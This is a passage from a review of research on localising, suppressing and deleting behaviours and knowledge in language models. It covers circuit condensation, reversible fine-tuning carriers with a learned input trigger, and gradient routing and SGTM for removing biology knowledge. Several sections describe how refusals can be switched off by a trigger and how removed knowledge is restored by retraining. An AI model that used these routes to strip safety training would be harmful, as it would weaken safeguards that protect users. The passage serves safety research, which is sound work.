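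It is also unclear how specific the cuts are. Some circuits have only three edges, and others have nearly 2,000. An edge that carries the input into an early MLP block might be vital to every task, and cutting random edges would rarely reveal this. Senthil Kumar checked whether condensing one behaviour affects the others. After condensation, the target's circuit was easier to find in the adapted model, by a factor of 16 for IOI, while the circuits for the other three tasks stayed the same size. This shows that the training is targeted, but showing the same for removal would require cutting the IOI circuit and measuring performance on the other three tasks.

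Small circuits can be checked exhaustively for redundant edges. Senthil Kumar tested every subset of edges in 19 circuits with at most 13 edges each. In 11 of them, no smaller subset could do the task, and most of the others could do it with one to three fewer edges. But these tests don't detect backups outside the circuit, which could preserve the behaviour after the circuit is removed.

Condensation would still need another step to remove a behaviour, because its models are not weight-sparse and a cut edge has no weight to delete. The adapter also raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9% before any removal.

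### Switching off a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

If a behaviour comes from fine-tuning, the developer already knows which weight changes produced it. Lin, He and colleagues (2026), in *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, use this to confine the behaviour to a subnetwork they call a carrier. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers.) They write the fine-tuned weights as

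W = W_base + M ⊙ ΔW

where W_base is the original matrix and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning. M is a grid of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so a zero in M cancels the change to that weight. The researchers train M and ΔW together to use as few ones as possible while keeping the loss on the behaviour below a set limit.

Setting all of M to zero restores the original model exactly, which is why the paper calls the carrier necessary "by construction". This guarantee holds whatever the carrier's size, and anyone who kept a copy of the original model can undo ordinary fine-tuning in the same way. A small carrier might also make it possible to undo one behaviour while keeping other things the model learned in fine-tuning, but each model here learned only one behaviour.

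The carriers are also not very small. Lin and colleagues taught four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to answer "I don't know" to everything, to refuse harmful requests, or to write like Shakespeare. Depending on the model, the mask cancelled 38% to 78% of the changes for the fixed answer, 59% to 84% for refusal, and 30% to 55% for style. Even with this smaller share cancelled for style, the sparse models lost much of the Shakespearean style. A style affects nearly every word, so it may need more of the network than a fixed reply does.

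Lin and colleagues wanted a switch that leaves the weights alone. They train a trigger of 20 artificial input vectors, placed before the prompt, that makes the carrier's activations and the model's predictions resemble those of the original model. With the trigger, the fixed answer almost disappeared, falling from at least 97.5% of responses to at most 1%. Refusals were harder to reverse:

| Model | Refusals before fine-tuning | With the carrier | With carrier and trigger |
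|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 32.0% | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 47.5% | 96.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 97.5% | 69.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 76.5% | 98.0% | 74.5% |

In Mistral-7B, well over half of the added refusals remained. The triggers for style removed nearly all of the added style but did more damage to the models' other abilities. DeepSeek-8B's MMLU score fell from 55.4% to 37.4%, and Mistral-7B's fell from 55.4% to 42.3%.

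Lin and colleagues tested whether the carrier helped by training triggers in the same way for ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six comparisons, the model with a carrier came closer to the original, though only slightly in Mistral-7B. Training the trigger to target the carrier's activations made little consistent difference, and a trigger trained only on the model's output did as well or better in four of the six cases. The sparse weight changes seem to make the behaviour easier to override in general.

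The trigger suppresses the behaviour, which returns when someone leaves the trigger out. Concentrating behaviour also carries a danger, because the same structure that helps an engineer switch off an unwanted habit could help an attacker switch off refusals. Developers want safety training to be hard to remove, so Lin and colleagues suggest leaving it spread across the network, or not releasing the sparse versions.

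### Sending unwanted data to its own weights

Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, so no earlier version of the model has all its other knowledge without the dangerous part. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), lets developers choose where a model may store certain knowledge before it learns it. In one experiment, they trained a transformer with 0.7 billion parameters and routed what it learned from 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then ablated those neurons and retrained the model on virology text. The effect extended well beyond the 20 words, with loss still 0.182 higher on text about hazardous biology, compared with 0.032 higher on educational web pages.

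Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is a later version, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a separate project from the study of neuron communities. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject. What happens during training depends on the label of the text:

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Learn | Stay fixed |
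| Labelled as wanted | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method in the first row keeps the rest of the model from learning the subject from labelled text, so it is less likely to contain a backup. The method in the second row trains the model without the reserved weights, so it depends on them less for everything else. Most methods for finished models have to search for a set of weights to remove that has these two properties, while SGTM tries to create one during training.

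The original method blocked some learning signals as they passed back through the network, which also disturbed the updates to weights that were meant to be trained. SGTM computes all the updates normally and then discards the unwanted ones. In the researchers' tests, this removed more of the unwanted knowledge and did less harm to the rest.

Developers can instead filter unwanted text out of the training data, but filters miss some of it. For example, an article about medicine may contain a lot of biology. SGTM copes better with missed text because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also mostly changes those weights.

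The researchers measured this leakage in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The proportion that leaked was smaller in larger models, although the largest one tested was still tiny by current standards.

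A more realistic test of SGTM used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons were reserved for biology. Two comparison models were trained on filtered text. The weak filter left out articles classified as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model.

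The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model that had never lost that ability. RMU is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a model that has already been trained.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

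The filtered models are a good benchmark because they saw little or none of the unwanted data. RMU's quick recovery suggests that most of the knowledge was still there, while the SGTM model had to relearn about as much as the filtered ones. The SGTM model's slightly worse general performance may have slowed its relearning a little. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with weakly filtered models stopped early to match its general performance, the difference disappeared later in retraining. SGTM therefore looks about as durable as filtering.

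SGTM needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance, a modest increase compared with that of weight-sparse training. One training run produces two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without, so a developer could offer the full version to vetted biologists and the reduced one to everyone else.

SGTM requires a developer to choose the subject before pretraining and to have a classifier that can recognise it. This suits a topic like virology better than a behaviour like deception, which may have no typical vocabulary and may depend on skills the model learns from all kinds of text. The evidence is also limited to how well small models predict text, which were too small for useful tests of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could restore some of what is missing by putting the information in the prompt.
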